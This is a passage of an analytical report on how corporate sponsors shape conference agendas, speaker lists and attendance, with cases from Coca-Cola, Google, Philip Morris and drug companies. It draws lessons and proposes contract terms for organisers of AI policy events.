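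However, the congress was about physical activity, so most of its sessions would have dealt with exercise whoever paid, and we cannot tell from the emails how much difference the money made. Coca-Cola may have gained more by choosing this congress over one on nutrition than from anything Applebaum suggested. In comments on draft federal rules, the American consumer group Public Citizen (1993) similarly predicted that drug companies would "largely sponsor conferences favorable to their products".

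Coca-Cola told the BMJ that it did not influence the outcomes of any scientific study (Griffin, 2020, *Coca-Cola sought to shift blame for obesity by funding public health conferences*). The company added that the emails predated its 2015 commitment to publish its funding and its 2016 research principles. The point about dates is fair, but the company denied influencing results, while the complaint was about the choice of topics.

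The International Society for Physical Activity and Health is the society behind the congress. Its president, Jasper Schipperijn, replied that local hosts had run the earlier congresses and that the society had not known anyone was discussing the programme with Coca-Cola. He called the sponsorship "unfortunate". In 2017 the society adopted a policy that rules out sponsors such as soft drinks companies.

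The evidence has other gaps. The requests covered only four universities, all American, so they produced only the messages Hallal sent to people there. The five exchanges do not include the sponsorship agreement, so it is unclear whether the agreement promised Coca-Cola a session or Hallal offered one. Wood and colleagues also do not report whether the 90-minute session took place as planned.

### The rules in medical education

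American doctors generally need continuing education to renew their licences, and drug companies help to pay for it. Around a quarter of the funding comes from industry, according to *Changes in U.S. medical school conflict of interest policies*. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) decides which organisations may offer accredited courses and sets the terms on which they may take company money. It first issued such rules in 1992, and the current version is its *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020).

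ACCME's restrictions would not have covered Coca-Cola. They apply to "ineligible companies", whose main business is making or selling healthcare products used by or on patients. A drinks company falls outside that definition even though it has an obvious stake in a conference on obesity. The table shows what each rule would have done in Rio if it had covered Coca-Cola.

| ACCME standard | Requirement | Effect on the Rio session |
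|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | The company's owners and employees have no influence or involvement in planning or in choosing teachers | Blocks it, because a vice-president helped to decide on it |
| 3 | Planners and teachers report all financial ties from the past 24 months; the organiser prevents bias from relevant ones and tells the audience about them | Allows it, but the audience learns that the company funded the study |
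| 4.1 | The organiser decides how to spend the money; the company pays no expenses directly | Stops Coca-Cola from paying for speakers' travel itself, though the organiser could do so with the company's money |
| 4.2 | Both sides sign an agreement before the event that sets out terms, conditions and purposes | Allows it, but a promised session would have to appear in writing |
| 4.3 | The organiser keeps accounts of the support and shows them on request | Allows it, but gives an inspector something to check |
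| 4.4 | The organiser names the sponsor to the audience, without logos | No effect |
| 5 | Company marketing and company-influenced sessions stay at least 30 minutes away from accredited teaching in the same space, clearly labelled | Applies to Coca-Cola's own symposia |

Standard 2.1 matters most here because it covers "involvement" as well as influence, so nobody has to prove that the phone call changed Hallal's mind. But it would not have covered Applebaum's emails to the professors, who were neither owners nor employees of Coca-Cola and did not run the congress. Standard 3 would have applied to the professors as speakers, but people can know that a speaker has a grant without knowing that the sponsor suggested the talk.

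ACCME also refuses to accredit any subsidiary of a drug or device company, even if a firewall separates the two. A company that wants to fund an accredited course must therefore use an organiser it does not own.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approached the problem from advertising law. A company may not promote a drug for uses that the agency has not approved, but doctors at an independent scientific meeting may discuss such uses freely. FDA's *Industry-Supported Scientific and Educational Activities* (1997) lists twelve factors that the agency weighs when it judges whether a meeting is independent. Several concern the programme:

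- whether the organiser kept full control of content and speakers, or the company scripted talks or picked points for emphasis;
- whether the event centres on a single product, and whether its title describes it fairly;
- whether the organiser could survive without the company's support;
- whether the company's sales or marketing staff drew up the invitation list;
- whether anyone has complained that the company tried to influence the content.

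FDA's *Final Guidance on Industry-Supported Scientific and Educational Activities* (1997), published with the agency's replies to critics, explains that failing the test is not an offence but makes an event subject to the rules on labelling and advertising. The agency also retreated from its 1992 draft, which had set out ten elements of a written agreement between company and organiser. The final text recommends an agreement but does not require one.

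The FDA also recognised anticipatory influence, describing an organiser who has reason to believe that future money depends on programmes that promote the company's products. Yet its guidance would not have covered the Rio session. Besides being limited to drugs and medical devices, it applies only to events that relate to the sponsor's products or competing ones. Under a test of this kind, an event paid for by a soft drinks company looks more independent if it discusses exercise instead of soft drinks.

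### Whether such rules reduce bias

Most researchers have measured bias by asking the audience. In *Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education*, Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues (2010) studied 213 accredited events that one university ran between 2005 and 2007. Companies paid at least half the costs of 46 of them. At the median event, 97 percent of those who answered said it was free of commercial bias, and the figure did not depend on how much companies had paid. *Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians* drew on over a million evaluations of online courses. Doctors reported bias in 0.84 percent of evaluations when a company had supported the course and in 0.48 percent when none had.

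The rules may be working, or the audience may be unable to see the bias. Evaluation forms cannot show which, and Steinman and colleagues say that subtler influence needs further study. Doctors are suspicious of sponsorship in general. Krupa (2011), in *Industry-supported CME offers potential for bias, study says*, reported that in a survey of 770 health professionals, nearly 90 percent said sponsorship could introduce bias, although only 15 percent would abolish it. Yet few doctors seem to notice bias in a course they have just taken.

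Jung and Fugh-Berman (2020), in *Marketing Messages in Continuing Medical Education (CME) Modules on Binge-Eating Disorder (BED)*, looked for every online course on the disorder in 2015, the year Shire's drug Vyvanse became the first approved treatment. They found 27, all from accredited providers and all funded by Shire. The drug is an amphetamine, but no course mentioned its potential for abuse or its most serious risks, which include stroke and sudden death. Twenty-nine slides appeared in more than one course, some in talks by speakers from different institutions, and Jung and Fugh-Berman suspect Shire supplied them.

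The researchers did not find the company's slides, and 13 of the 29 circulated only among colleagues at one clinic. They also found no unsponsored courses to compare with the sponsored ones, which may matter more than the slides. Every accredited online course they could find on this disorder existed because Shire had paid for it. Shire had no formal say over the content, but it had decided that doctors would hear about the subject, and none of ACCME's rules covers that decision.

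Medscape, which published three of the courses, replied that its reviewers had found no bias. Fugh-Berman and Jung (2020), in *Response*, countered that companies design biased courses "not to raise suspicion". They may be right, but if a review that finds no bias counts as no evidence, it is hard to show that any course is unbiased.

Cervero and Gaines's *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias*, a review that ACCME commissioned and paid for, found no study that had tested whether company support biases accredited courses. According to Policy & Medicine's *ACCME CME Literature Review Demonstrates the Effectiveness of CME* (2014), the accreditor's chief executive took this as evidence that its rules work, but a lack of studies cannot show whether they do. The Carlat Psychiatry Blog (2008) had complained that an earlier review set aside 29 studies of drug companies and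 doctors because none measured patient outcomes, when the question was whether the courses were biased.

Opposing sides have since used this lack of evidence. In *Framework for industry engagement and quality principles for industry-provided medical education* (Allen, Donde and colleagues, 2017), staff of several drug companies cited reviews of this kind to argue for a larger industry role in European courses. The head of ACCME replied in *Independence from industry cannot be compromised* (McMahon, 2017), citing Cervero and Gaines as a sign that strict rules were working. The studies of resort symposia and the subsidised diltiazem course did find changes in prescribing, but they describe events from before 1992, so they cannot settle the matter either. A rule like Standard 2.1 would stop a deal like the one in Rio if the organiser obeyed it, but nobody has shown that such a rule makes the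 resulting programme less favourable to the sponsor.

### Disputes over the agenda in AI ethics

For years, people have accused technology companies of steering discussion of AI ethics. In 2019 The Intercept published an essay by Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who argued that companies had promoted "ethical AI" to keep attention on voluntary principles and away from legal limits. The essay is an insider's account of a laboratory and its funders, and does not show that a sponsor changed a conference programme.

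The same year Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, criticised the group's ethics guidelines in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and wrote that the final text reduced them to "critical concerns" after other members objected. Organisers should worry about a similar change to an agenda, in which a question about what to prohibit becomes a question about where to be cautious. But this is one member's account, and the Commission, not a company, had convened the group. Companies had influence because their people were members.

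There is less evidence about events. Neither the Grey Hoodie Project's count of workshop organisers nor the published New America emails show a company asking for a change of topic. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (2026) warns that influence often starts with the research agenda, but it is about research funding and relies on lessons from other industries. No emails like Applebaum's appear to have become public between an AI developer and the organisers of a policy event.

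What follows is therefore inferred from developers' commercial interests. Each question in the table's second column is worth discussing, and an honest speaker could answer it well. But a programme made up only of such questions would leave out much of what a regulator has to decide.

| Subject | Question a developer might like to see asked | Related question it might prefer to leave out |
|---|---|---|
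| Harm to users | How can schools and employers teach people to use AI carefully? | When should the developer pay compensation? |
| Safety testing | What should a good test measure? | Who can stop a release when a model fails? |
| Jobs | How can workers learn to use AI? | Should companies that replace workers pay towards their support? |
| Training data | How can AI make archives and books easier to search? | Did the people who wrote them agree, and should they be paid? |
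| Market power | How can a country stay ahead of its rivals? | Should a few companies control both the models and the computers they run on? |

Teaching people to use AI carefully is the nearest equivalent to exercise in Rio, since it is sensible advice that places the responsibility on the user. But developers do not all want the same things. One that already tests its models heavily may welcome a session on compulsory testing, because the requirement would cost a smaller rival more. An organiser should consider the particular sponsor and the rules under discussion rather than assume that a developer always prefers the milder question.

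### Terms for an AI event

An organiser can adapt the medical rules into a short agreement. The definition of an interested sponsor should follow the event's subject, so that it catches the AI equivalent of a drinks company at an obesity conference, such as a cloud provider or a foundation with shares in a developer. The main clauses might read:

1. The programme committee alone decides topics, titles, speakers and publications. The sponsor may suggest topics only through the public call, and the organiser will publish its suggestions.
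2. The money supports the whole event. No session or prize depends on it or carries the sponsor's name.
3. One named person deals with the sponsor and takes no part in choosing the programme.
4. The sponsor pays in full before the committee starts work. Neither side discusses further funding until the organiser has published the results.
5. The sponsor pays no speaker or guest directly.
6. Any event that the sponsor holds nearby takes place in another room, under the sponsor's name and outside the official programme.
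7. This document, which the organiser will publish, contains everything the two sides have promised each other. If the sponsor breaks it, the organiser may say so publicly and keep the money.

The third clause would have prevented Hallal's phone calls with Coca-Cola, or at least kept him away from the programme. If a local host runs the event, the agreement should bind the host too, since the society behind the Rio congress says it knew nothing of the talks with Coca-Cola. The fourth clause is for organisers who guess what a sponsor wants. Some companies will refuse to pay so early, and a fixed payment date that does not depend on the content is an acceptable second best. The seventh does the job of an accreditor, because no outside body can withdraw an AI conference's status. FAccT already follows the substance of the first two. Nobody appears to have tested whether such clauses change what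 an AI event discusses.

A contract cannot control which events a sponsor chooses to fund, or which topics an organiser drops before anyone signs. The best protection is for the organiser to publish a draft list of questions before approaching any sponsor, and to ask people with opposing interests, such as a trade union, an insurer and a small competitor of the likely sponsor, what is missing. Sponsors then decide whether to support a programme that already includes, for example, a session on liability. If that session later disappears, anyone can see from the draft list that it was planned and ask the organiser why it was dropped.

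## Choosing the speakers

A sponsor with no say over the questions can still influence the answers by helping to choose the speakers. The best-documented case in technology policy involves the Law & Economics Center, which ran the Manne courses for judges. By 2011 the centre was at George Mason University, near Washington, and its director was Henry Butler, who had also run it around 1990.

### Google's suggestions at George Mason

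In June 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, was investigating whether Google favoured its own shopping and travel sites in search results. On 8 June Google gave the centre $25,000 for its courses for state attorneys general. Eight days later the centre held a conference on competition and regulation in internet search, the first of three. Google's donations reached $762,000 by the end of 2013, according to *Google's insidious shadow lobbying* (Salon, 2015), which drew on cancelled cheques obtained through a records request.

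Google's share of the centre's budget was probably about 5 percent, based on the budgets the centre reported of $5 million in 2011 and $6.5 million in 2013, though Salon calls it a significant part. A cap on each sponsor's contribution would not have ruled out a share that small, yet the centre's staff still asked Google for names.

In 2014 The Washington Post published emails between the centre and Google's policy staff. According to AlterNet's summary of the report, Google's staff suggested speakers and guests and asked the centre not to publicise the company's involvement. Salon adds that they specified which regulators, law enforcement officials and congressional staff to invite, including Beth Wilkinson, the lawyer working on the FTC's case against Google. The Post reported that experts at the conference "forcefully rejected the need for the government to take action against Google"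 in front of some of the officials who would help decide the matter.

Later accounts disagree about which conference this was. AlterNet counts two, in 2011 and 2012, and has Google openly co-sponsoring only the first. Tech Transparency Project's *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers* places the emails about inviting FTC officials in 2011. The centre's own agendas, for *The Law and Economics of Search Engines and Online Advertising* (2011), the *Second Annual Conference on Competition, Search, and Social Media* (2012) and the *Third Annual Conference on Competition Policy in Search and Social Media* (2013), show three:

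| Date | Sponsor named on the agenda | Google staff speaking | Serving federal officials on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2011 | Google, as co-sponsor | Two | None |
| 16 May 2012 | None | None | A Justice Department economist, as moderator |
| 15 May 2013 | None | None | An FTC commissioner and an FTC lawyer |

Google's name appeared directly under the title of the 2011 agenda, so the conference with the hidden sponsor was probably the one in 2012. Google may also have suggested guests for 2011, which would explain the other date. The 2013 conference opened with a panel on the FTC's Google investigation, and Google was still funding the centre that year. Google and the university both acknowledged in general terms that the company was a donor, but the later agendas did not disclose it.

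Eric Goldman, a law professor who spoke at the conference in 2011, thought it much more "Google-partisan" than most academic events. According to his account, *George Mason “Law and Economics of Search Engines and Online Advertising” Conference*, two speakers worked for Google, at least two more acknowledged its financial support, and several others were clearly friendly to it. A Google engineer was the only lunchtime keynote speaker. The three speakers on the opening panel largely dismissed the idea that search has strong network effects. Network effects make a service more valuable as more people use it, which can make a leading company hard to displace.

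Critics of Google spoke too. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School shared a panel with a Google economist, and Frank Pasquale of Seton Hall Law School argued for public oversight of Google's ranking methods. Damien Geradin, a competition lawyer, argued that search advertising was a separate market, a conclusion unfavorable to Google, which dominates that market. But Goldman noticed that the audience questioned Edelman more heavily than it did the Google economist.

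The 2012 event is probably the one that Google helped to arrange while asking the centre to keep quiet about its role, yet by the usual measures the programme looked more independent than the 2011 one. No one from Google spoke, no company's name appeared, and Pasquale sat on two of the four panels. In 2011, guests could at least take the sponsor's influence into account.

It is harder to tell whether Google's suggestions changed the line-up. The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016) describes emails in which a Google representative recommended Catherine Tucker, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose research Google had funded, for a 2012 event. Tucker spoke at the centre's conference that May, but she had also spoken there the year before. According to Salon, which first reported the emails, James Cooper, the centre's research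 director, asked Google whom to invite to a half-day symposium. All three agendas fill a whole day, so Google may have recommended Tucker for a different event.

The conferences' effect on the investigation is also unknown. The FTC closed it without charges, against the advice of some of its staff, and Salon concludes that Google spent its money well. But during the same period Google also more than doubled its lobbying spending and hired twelve outside lobbying firms. The conferences did bring the company's preferred experts close to the agency. Joshua Wright, a George Mason law professor who moderated a panel in 2011 and spoke on another in 2012, became an FTC commissioner and had to promise to stay out of Google matters for two years.

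Goldman also mentions that the centre had held a similar event in 2009 sponsored by Microsoft, Google's rival in search. He offers this as a sign that the centre dealt with all sides, and over several years it may have done. But an official who attended only one of these events heard the experts assembled for that sponsor. If each event leans towards its sponsor, every audience gets a slanted programme, even though the series as a whole can be balanced.

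### The invitation list at McGill

Google suggested names to an organiser who could have ignored them, but Philip Morris once drew up an entire guest list. In August 1989 the company was expecting two damaging reports on second-hand smoke, one from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Andrew Whist, its head of corporate affairs, proposed an international symposium to "neutralize" them. The symposium took place at McGill University in Montreal on 3 and 4 November.

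SourceWatch's *McGill University ETS Symposium*, a wiki page by critics of the industry, quotes the planning memos at length. (ETS, or environmental tobacco smoke, is the industry's usual term for second-hand smoke.) John Rupp, a lawyer at the company's law firm, Covington & Burling, did much of the planning. Donald Ecobichon, a McGill toxicologist who had already worked for the industry, got permission for the medical school to act as the sponsor. Attendance was by invitation only, with no publicity before, during or straight after the event. The planners would choose a keynote speaker for each health question to explain what scientists did not yet know about it and recommend more research.

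Research based on the industry's files gives some idea of how much of the programme it filled. *Tobacco industry efforts at discrediting scientific knowledge of environmental tobacco smoke* (2001) cites a document from the Tobacco Institute, the American companies' lobbying group, listing four of the institute's scientists to give keynote papers. Another report put the figure at seven of the ten, plus the closing summary. Both describe plans, so they are better evidence of what the industry wanted than of who finally spoke.

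Accounts of attendance differ too. The planners expected between 50 and 70 people. RightOnCanada, a campaign group, counts 80 participants in *The “McGill conference” is today cited as a model for the manipulation* and says that Philip Morris's lawyers invited and paid for all of them. SourceWatch puts attendance at perhaps 90 in one place, and at more than 60 scientists and over 40 company staff and lawyers in another. Some of the difference probably depends on whether company people count as participants. An ordinary book publisher issued the proceedings as *Environmental tobacco smoke* (Ecobichon and Wu, 1990).

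A note from a meeting of British tobacco companies describes how lawyers approached possible consultants. They asked whether a scientist was interested in indoor air quality and did not mention tobacco. They collected CVs, removed obvious "anti-smokers", and only then asked for "a genuine opinion". Speakers chosen this way may believe everything they say, so the sponsor doesn't need to script their talks. A rule against scripting, such as those in medical education, would have prohibited little of this. When papers from a sponsored symposium favour the sponsor, the choice of authors can be enough to explain it.

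Ecobichon warned the planners that he could not easily keep other McGill doctors out if they wanted to come. They decided that a few people whom the industry had not invited "probably won't hurt". So a few independent guests are poor evidence that an event is open. Philip Morris had also considered waiting for other people's conferences, but found that this left its consultants with nowhere to speak. Its 1988 plan for Europe recommended finding third parties to sponsor suitable events wherever possible.

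### Critics with harmless topics

Henry Manne, unlike the planners at McGill, invited eminent people who disagreed with him. But Priest complains in *Henry Manne and the Market Measure of Intellectual Influence* (1999) that the liberals among them had to teach subjects far from their own. Ash and colleagues, who quote Priest, add that the conservative instructors taught more emphatically.

Butler (1999), in *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges*, calls Manne a mentor and gives a predictably friendlier account, but its details support part of the complaint. Paul Samuelson used to open his first session by telling the judges that he was there to provide "ideological balance" among free-market economists. Besides discussing investments, he defended free trade, and many judges came away thinking him fairly conservative. In the evenings a judge would usually ask Samuelson which of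 his colleagues' ideas he rejected, and he would answer vaguely about the proper role of government. Milton Friedman had told the first class that consumers would be better off without most of the laws the judges were applying.

One judge, Thomas Brett of Oklahoma, had expected conservative propaganda. He was reassured to find both Samuelson and Friedman on the faculty and wrote that the approach had "always been balanced".

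Butler's account suggests that Samuelson chose his own subjects and accepted the basic price theory that his colleagues taught, so perhaps there was less to argue about than Priest implies. But Butler also quotes a critic who found that the centre, in an early annual report, had praised its programmes for avoiding the "monotonous political liberalism" of academic economics.

Counting the speakers on each side would not reveal a skewed choice of topics, because the count treats a talk on any subject as equal to a talk on the disputed one. Here is an invented workshop on AI rules with eight speakers:

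| Question | Speakers who favour stricter rules | Speakers who oppose them |
|---|---|---|
| Who should pay when an AI system causes harm? | 0 | 2 |
| When may a regulator stop a release? | 0 | 2 |
| How did countries come to regulate cars? | 2 | 0 |
| What do people think of AI? | 2 | 0 |

The totals are four against four, but none against four on the two questions that a regulator has to decide. An organiser who fills in such a table before sending invitations will see the gap in time to fix it. The table should also record how long each person speaks, whether anyone can reply, and who has the last word. Google's engineer in 2011 was one of more than a dozen speakers, but he had a session to himself. The George Mason line-up leaned towards Google for a different reason. Pasquale did speak on regulation that day, but many of the other speakers were friends of Google.

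### Rules for choosing, and how they fail

An obvious first safeguard is a programme committee whose members take no money from the sponsor. Cooper, who asked Google for names, worked for a centre that Google funded. Deciding what counts as taking money is difficult. The 24-month period that medical educators use is reasonable for fees, grants and consultancy. Extending the rule to anyone whose university has accepted a gift from the sponsor would disqualify most of the people a computing or law conference might want. The organiser could instead ask whether the member's own salary, students or research group depends on the sponsor. Members who meet this test may still hope to apply for the sponsor's next grant, and the committee can agree not to do so for a year or two. Some good people will refuse to serve on those terms, and the remaining members will need more time to learn who is working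 on what.

An open call for papers lets in people whom neither the committee nor the sponsor has heard of. It takes months of lead time and many hours of reading, so it suits a large conference better than a dialogue among thirty people. It also doesn't screen out funding ties that are already common in the field. In January 2016 the FTC held PrivacyCon, a conference of submitted papers meant to inform its policy on privacy. Tech Transparency Project's *Google-Funded Speakers Dominate Policy Conferences* found that 23 of the 41 speakers had financial ties to Google, and that 13 of the 19 papers had authors with such ties. Only two papers disclosed them.

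That count should be treated with caution because the group behind it received money from Oracle, a rival of Google, as The Intercept pointed out. The count also included people whose only tie to Google was a present or past employer that had taken its money. There is no sign that Google picked any of the speakers, and some of the researchers it had funded criticised the company. Nick Feamster of Princeton described security flaws in a Google-owned thermostat, and Roxana Geambasu of Columbia presented evidence that Google's adverts broke its own policy on sensitive subjects. Cooper, another speaker, asked whether there was evidence of harm and did not mention Google's gifts to his centre.

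The FTC's call could not correct for years of research funding. Salon found one Google-funded academic study on antitrust in 2010, five in 2011 and ten in 2012, as the investigation went on. *Google Academics Inc*, which used a broader dataset, counts at least 50 studies by Google-funded academics between 2011 and 2013. A company that funds research on a subject also funds some of the people who will later speak at conferences on it. An organised sponsor can exploit an open call more directly by encouraging all its consultants to apply. In the late 1980s the Tobacco Institute had 37 scientists whom it expected to take part in conferences on second-hand smoke.

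If the committee publishes its selection criteria before it sees any names, applicants can check whether it followed them. But a criterion such as "leading experts" or "practical experience of building AI systems" can sound neutral and still favour the sponsor's employees and grantees. Requirements for the programme as a whole work better, such as having a speaker from each serious position on each main question. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed another in the Intercept article: "at least one voice on every panel that didn't take money". This is easy to check if speakers are honest about their funding.

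The easiest safeguard is for the organiser to publish every name the sponsor suggests with the programme, marking those it invited. Sponsors often know good people, and Tucker was plainly qualified to discuss online advertising. Publishing the names lets the organiser use such advice openly. At George Mason, this would have exposed more than any of the other measures, since outsiders learned of the emails only because the university is public and had to release them. The record can miss suggestions made by telephone, which the organisers of the Rio congress used. It also leaves out critics whom the organiser never invited for fear of annoying the sponsor, so the committee should list the people it considered and dropped, at least in its private minutes.

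Finally, the organiser can invite some critics and let them choose their own topics. The programme will be less tidy, with overlapping talks and perhaps one that few people attend. The critics may also avoid the main dispute, if Butler is right that Samuelson preferred to talk about investments. It is better to let each critic choose a subject and also give each one a place in the session on the most disputed question. The committee should ask the critics who else is missing, and should check who funds them, because a critic of one company may have a grant from its competitor.

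### When most of the experts have ties

This is harder in AI, because developers employ many of the leading researchers and also support many of those who stayed in universities. PrivacyCon gives a rough idea of the proportions in a neighbouring field, since 23 of its 41 speakers (about 56 percent) had ties to Google. Had the FTC picked four of them at random for a panel, the chance that all four had Google ties would have been about 9 percent, so a small adjustment would usually have satisfied Ohm's rule. If 80 percent of the available experts had ties to one company, about 41 percent of such panels would break the rule. These panels would also be most common on topics where a company has the most at stake. At a George Mason symposium in 2016, four of the five speakers on a panel about the antitrust investigations of Google had financial ties to the company.

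People with no ties then become scarce, and organisers keep inviting the same ones. Pasquale spoke at George Mason in 2011 and was the only panellist with two places in 2012. Organisers may simply have been interested in his argument, but when they rely on a few familiar critics, audiences hear a narrow range of criticism. This matters more where the law is new. Ohm observed that privacy lawyers relied on academics more than lawyers in most other fields did, because privacy law had so few clear rules. Officials writing the first rules for AI are in much the same position.

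Barring every speaker with ties to an interested sponsor would exclude the best-informed people, so it is more practical to set different rules for different roles. The programme committee and session chairs should have no such ties, because they decide who speaks and for how long. Academics with industry grants can speak if the programme names the funder beside the talk. Developers' employees can explain what their company does and answer questions about it, but someone else should open and close any session on what the law should require.

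The organiser can also invite speakers from outside AI, such as a lawyer who has litigated over defective medical devices, an insurer who prices the risk of industrial accidents or an aircraft inspector. They may know little about language models, but they know a lot about what happens when a company tests its own product. They will need a technical briefing, ideally from more than one source, and a fee, since no AI grant pays for their time. The committee should also check academics' foundation grants, since some donors hold shares in AI developers.

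Sometimes the committee will still find nobody without ties who can speak to a question. The organiser should then say so in the programme, and can send the main paper to a critic abroad or in another field for a written reply, which the chair reads out in the session.

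## Deciding who is in the room and who pays to be there

A sponsor with no say over topics or speakers can still gain a lot if its staff meet the right guests. If a company's lawyer talks privately over coffee with the official drafting a rule, the company's critics can't hear and respond as they could to a public talk. The company may also learn which options an agency is considering months before the public does, and an official with a technical question will probably call someone they have already met.

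The guest list also determines whose claims go unchallenged. If no one present knows enough to contradict the company, officials may accept its version of the facts. Even an organiser who runs a fair programme can therefore sell a sponsor influence over who attends.

### Buying a place beside the painkiller regulators

Starting in 2002, professors Dennis Turk of the University of Washington and Robert Dworkin of the University of Rochester held private meetings on how companies should test painkillers. They called the group IMMPACT (Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials). The guests were academics, drug company employees, and officials from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency. FDA officials who regulated painkillers sat on the steering committee and wrote papers with company employees, according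 to CJR's *WaPo eyes FDA access-peddling by academics* (2013).

The companies paid to attend, while the officials attended free. Fierce Biotech's *Pharma companies paid $25K to attend academics' summit on FDA trial rules*, which follows a Washington Post report, gives the price as $25,000 a meeting. The Milwaukee Journal Sentinel reported that a handful of companies each year paid up to $35,000 to send a representative. Prices may have changed over time, since one of the organisers' emails mentions $20,000. The public learned of the fees in October 2013, after Craig Mayton, an Ohio lawyer, obtained the emails from the University of Washington through a records request.

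In their emails, the two professors were unusually frank about what the fee bought. When the drug company Eli Lilly balked at the price in 2003, one wrote to the other that the companies were "getting a huge amount for little money", according to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine. He then listed the benefits, starting with "impact on FDA thinking, exposure to FDA thinking" and including contact with leading academics. Another company had come up with only $10,000. When its representative heard that ten companies had already signed up, he asked whether it cost $250,000 to hold a meeting in Washington, and Dworkin gave him what he called "our standard response".

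The representative had a point, because a fee that covers a guest's share of the room and lunches is different from one based on the value of access to regulators. Part of the money went to the professors, who collected as much as $50,000 each for research accounts, assistants and expenses.

An NIH employee worried that people would criticise the payments if they became public, and offered to host an open meeting on government premises instead. Dworkin declined, replying that he could hardly see an open meeting producing "consensus recommendations".

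The FDA said it knew of no improprieties. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *Reports*, Steven Immergut, an assistant commissioner, said that such partnerships bring together expertise from every part of drug development. He added that the officials' recent discussions had been on how to design painkiller trials in general and "not on matters specific to any particular analgesic product". The FDA's staff received no money for attending, though two of them later became consultants to drug companies.

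Immergut's distinction between trial design and individual drugs is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rule about trials applies to every painkiller that any of the companies develops, while a favour to one drug helps one company once. American painkiller sales were then about $9 billion a year. A company with one percent of that market took in $25,000 roughly every two and a half hours, so even a very small advantage from the meetings would have been worth the fee.

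It is harder to say whether the meetings changed the rules. Kivela (2014), in *Critics of Zohydro ER Approval Suspect Conflict of Interest with Pharmaceutical Industry*, reports an allegation that the meetings led the FDA to accept "enriched enrollment". Before the main comparison in a trial with this design, researchers drop patients who respond badly to the drug or cannot tolerate it, which makes it easier to show that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA may have accepted the method on its merits, because it can show whether a drug works in the people it suits. The published emails do not settle the question. Two senators also suspected, without proof, that the meetings had influenced the approval of Zohydro, a strong new opioid.

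IMMPACT joined a public-private partnership with the FDA in 2011 and has continued its work. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, a later statement from the group by Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Bair and colleagues, declares that drug and device companies supported the partnership with unrestricted grants. This is better than charging companies to attend, but a company that gives an unrestricted grant may still expect an invitation.

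### Free courses for competition officials and judges

Joshua Wright, the George Mason professor who had to stay out of Google matters when he joined the FTC, later directed the Global Antitrust Institute at the university's law school. The institute teaches economics to judges and competition officials. In 2019 it organised and paid for a week-long conference in California for competition officials from countries including Australia, Brazil, China and Japan.

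The New York Times examined the institute's finances the following year. ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Qualcomm Support Global Antitrust Institute* reports that the newspaper found cheques for hundreds of thousands of dollars from Google and Amazon, and a three-year agreement worth millions with the chip designer Qualcomm. This money was a key part of the institute's $2.1 million budget for the year to June 2019. All three companies faced antitrust investigations. The Times said the classes favoured a hands-off approach to competition law. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, said that the donations were small for such companies, and that even a slightly lower chance of losing a big case would repay them many times over.

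Unlike the drug companies, the donors did not buy seats. The Global Antitrust Institute says that it takes general support, accepts no money that would limit how it works, and does not submit its teaching materials to anyone for approval. If so, it has the firewall that earlier sections recommend. But a donor does not need to edit lectures it already agrees with. Its money can pay for more officials to attend, and for the travel and hotels that make a week away from the office attractive.

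Wright replied that the curriculum and lectures were online for anyone to judge, and that agencies around the world kept choosing to send their staff. This is a better answer than IMMPACT could give, because critics can read what the officials heard. He said the institute had trained more than 850 foreign judges and regulators. An undated page on the institute's website gives figures of more than 250 foreign judges and over 230 enforcement officials.

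The results abroad are ambiguous. Global Antitrust Institute's *GAI Antitrust Economics Institute for Federal Judges* lists a two-day seminar on digital platforms that the institute held at Brazil's competition authority in Brasília in 2017. In 2019 a Brazilian tribunal dismissed three investigations of Google for lack of evidence, which may have been the right decision. By 2020 Brazil was investigating the company again. GXpress' *Google 'backed' thinktank that criticised ACCC findings* (2020) reports that Australia's regulator had sent officials to California, and that the institute had attacked the regulator's preliminary report on technology companies in a 24-page submission. Australia also went on investigating Google.

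American judges attend as well. The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) used state public records to count nearly 60 federal judges at the institute's seminars over several years. Many of them now oversee major antitrust cases. The locations included Hawaii, Portugal, Florence and Napa. At the Hawaii seminar in June 2022, five members of George Mason's law school gave all 16 talks, according to one judge's form in U.S. Courts' *Privately Funded Seminar Disclosure Report* (2024). Wright gave four, and James Cooper, who had once asked Google whom to invite to a symposium, gave three, including one on privacy as a competition value.

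Hearing opposing lawyers in court gives a judge some protection against one-sided teaching. But the lawyers argue about one case, while a course supplies the concepts the judge uses to assess their arguments, and nobody from outside the law school came to the Hawaii seminar to question those concepts. The research on the Manne courses suggests this could affect rulings, though nobody has tested whether the institute's seminars do.

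Other groups with strong views also teach judges. U.S. Courts' *Report of Privately Funded Seminars* (2026) lists a climate seminar in North Carolina funded by the Environmental Law Institute, and a summit on alternatives to prison whose funders included law firms and the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures. Seminars for judges have begun to cover AI. One that George Mason held in Orlando in November 2025 included a talk on large language models called "LLMs and the Common Law".

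### What Brookings offered its donors

Think tanks can offer donors access to officials without selling tickets or running courses. In August 2016 The New York Times and the New England Center for Investigative Reporting published an investigation based on thousands of pages of internal documents, most of them from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In the documents, corporate donors were promised "donation benefits", including events where their executives could meet government officials.

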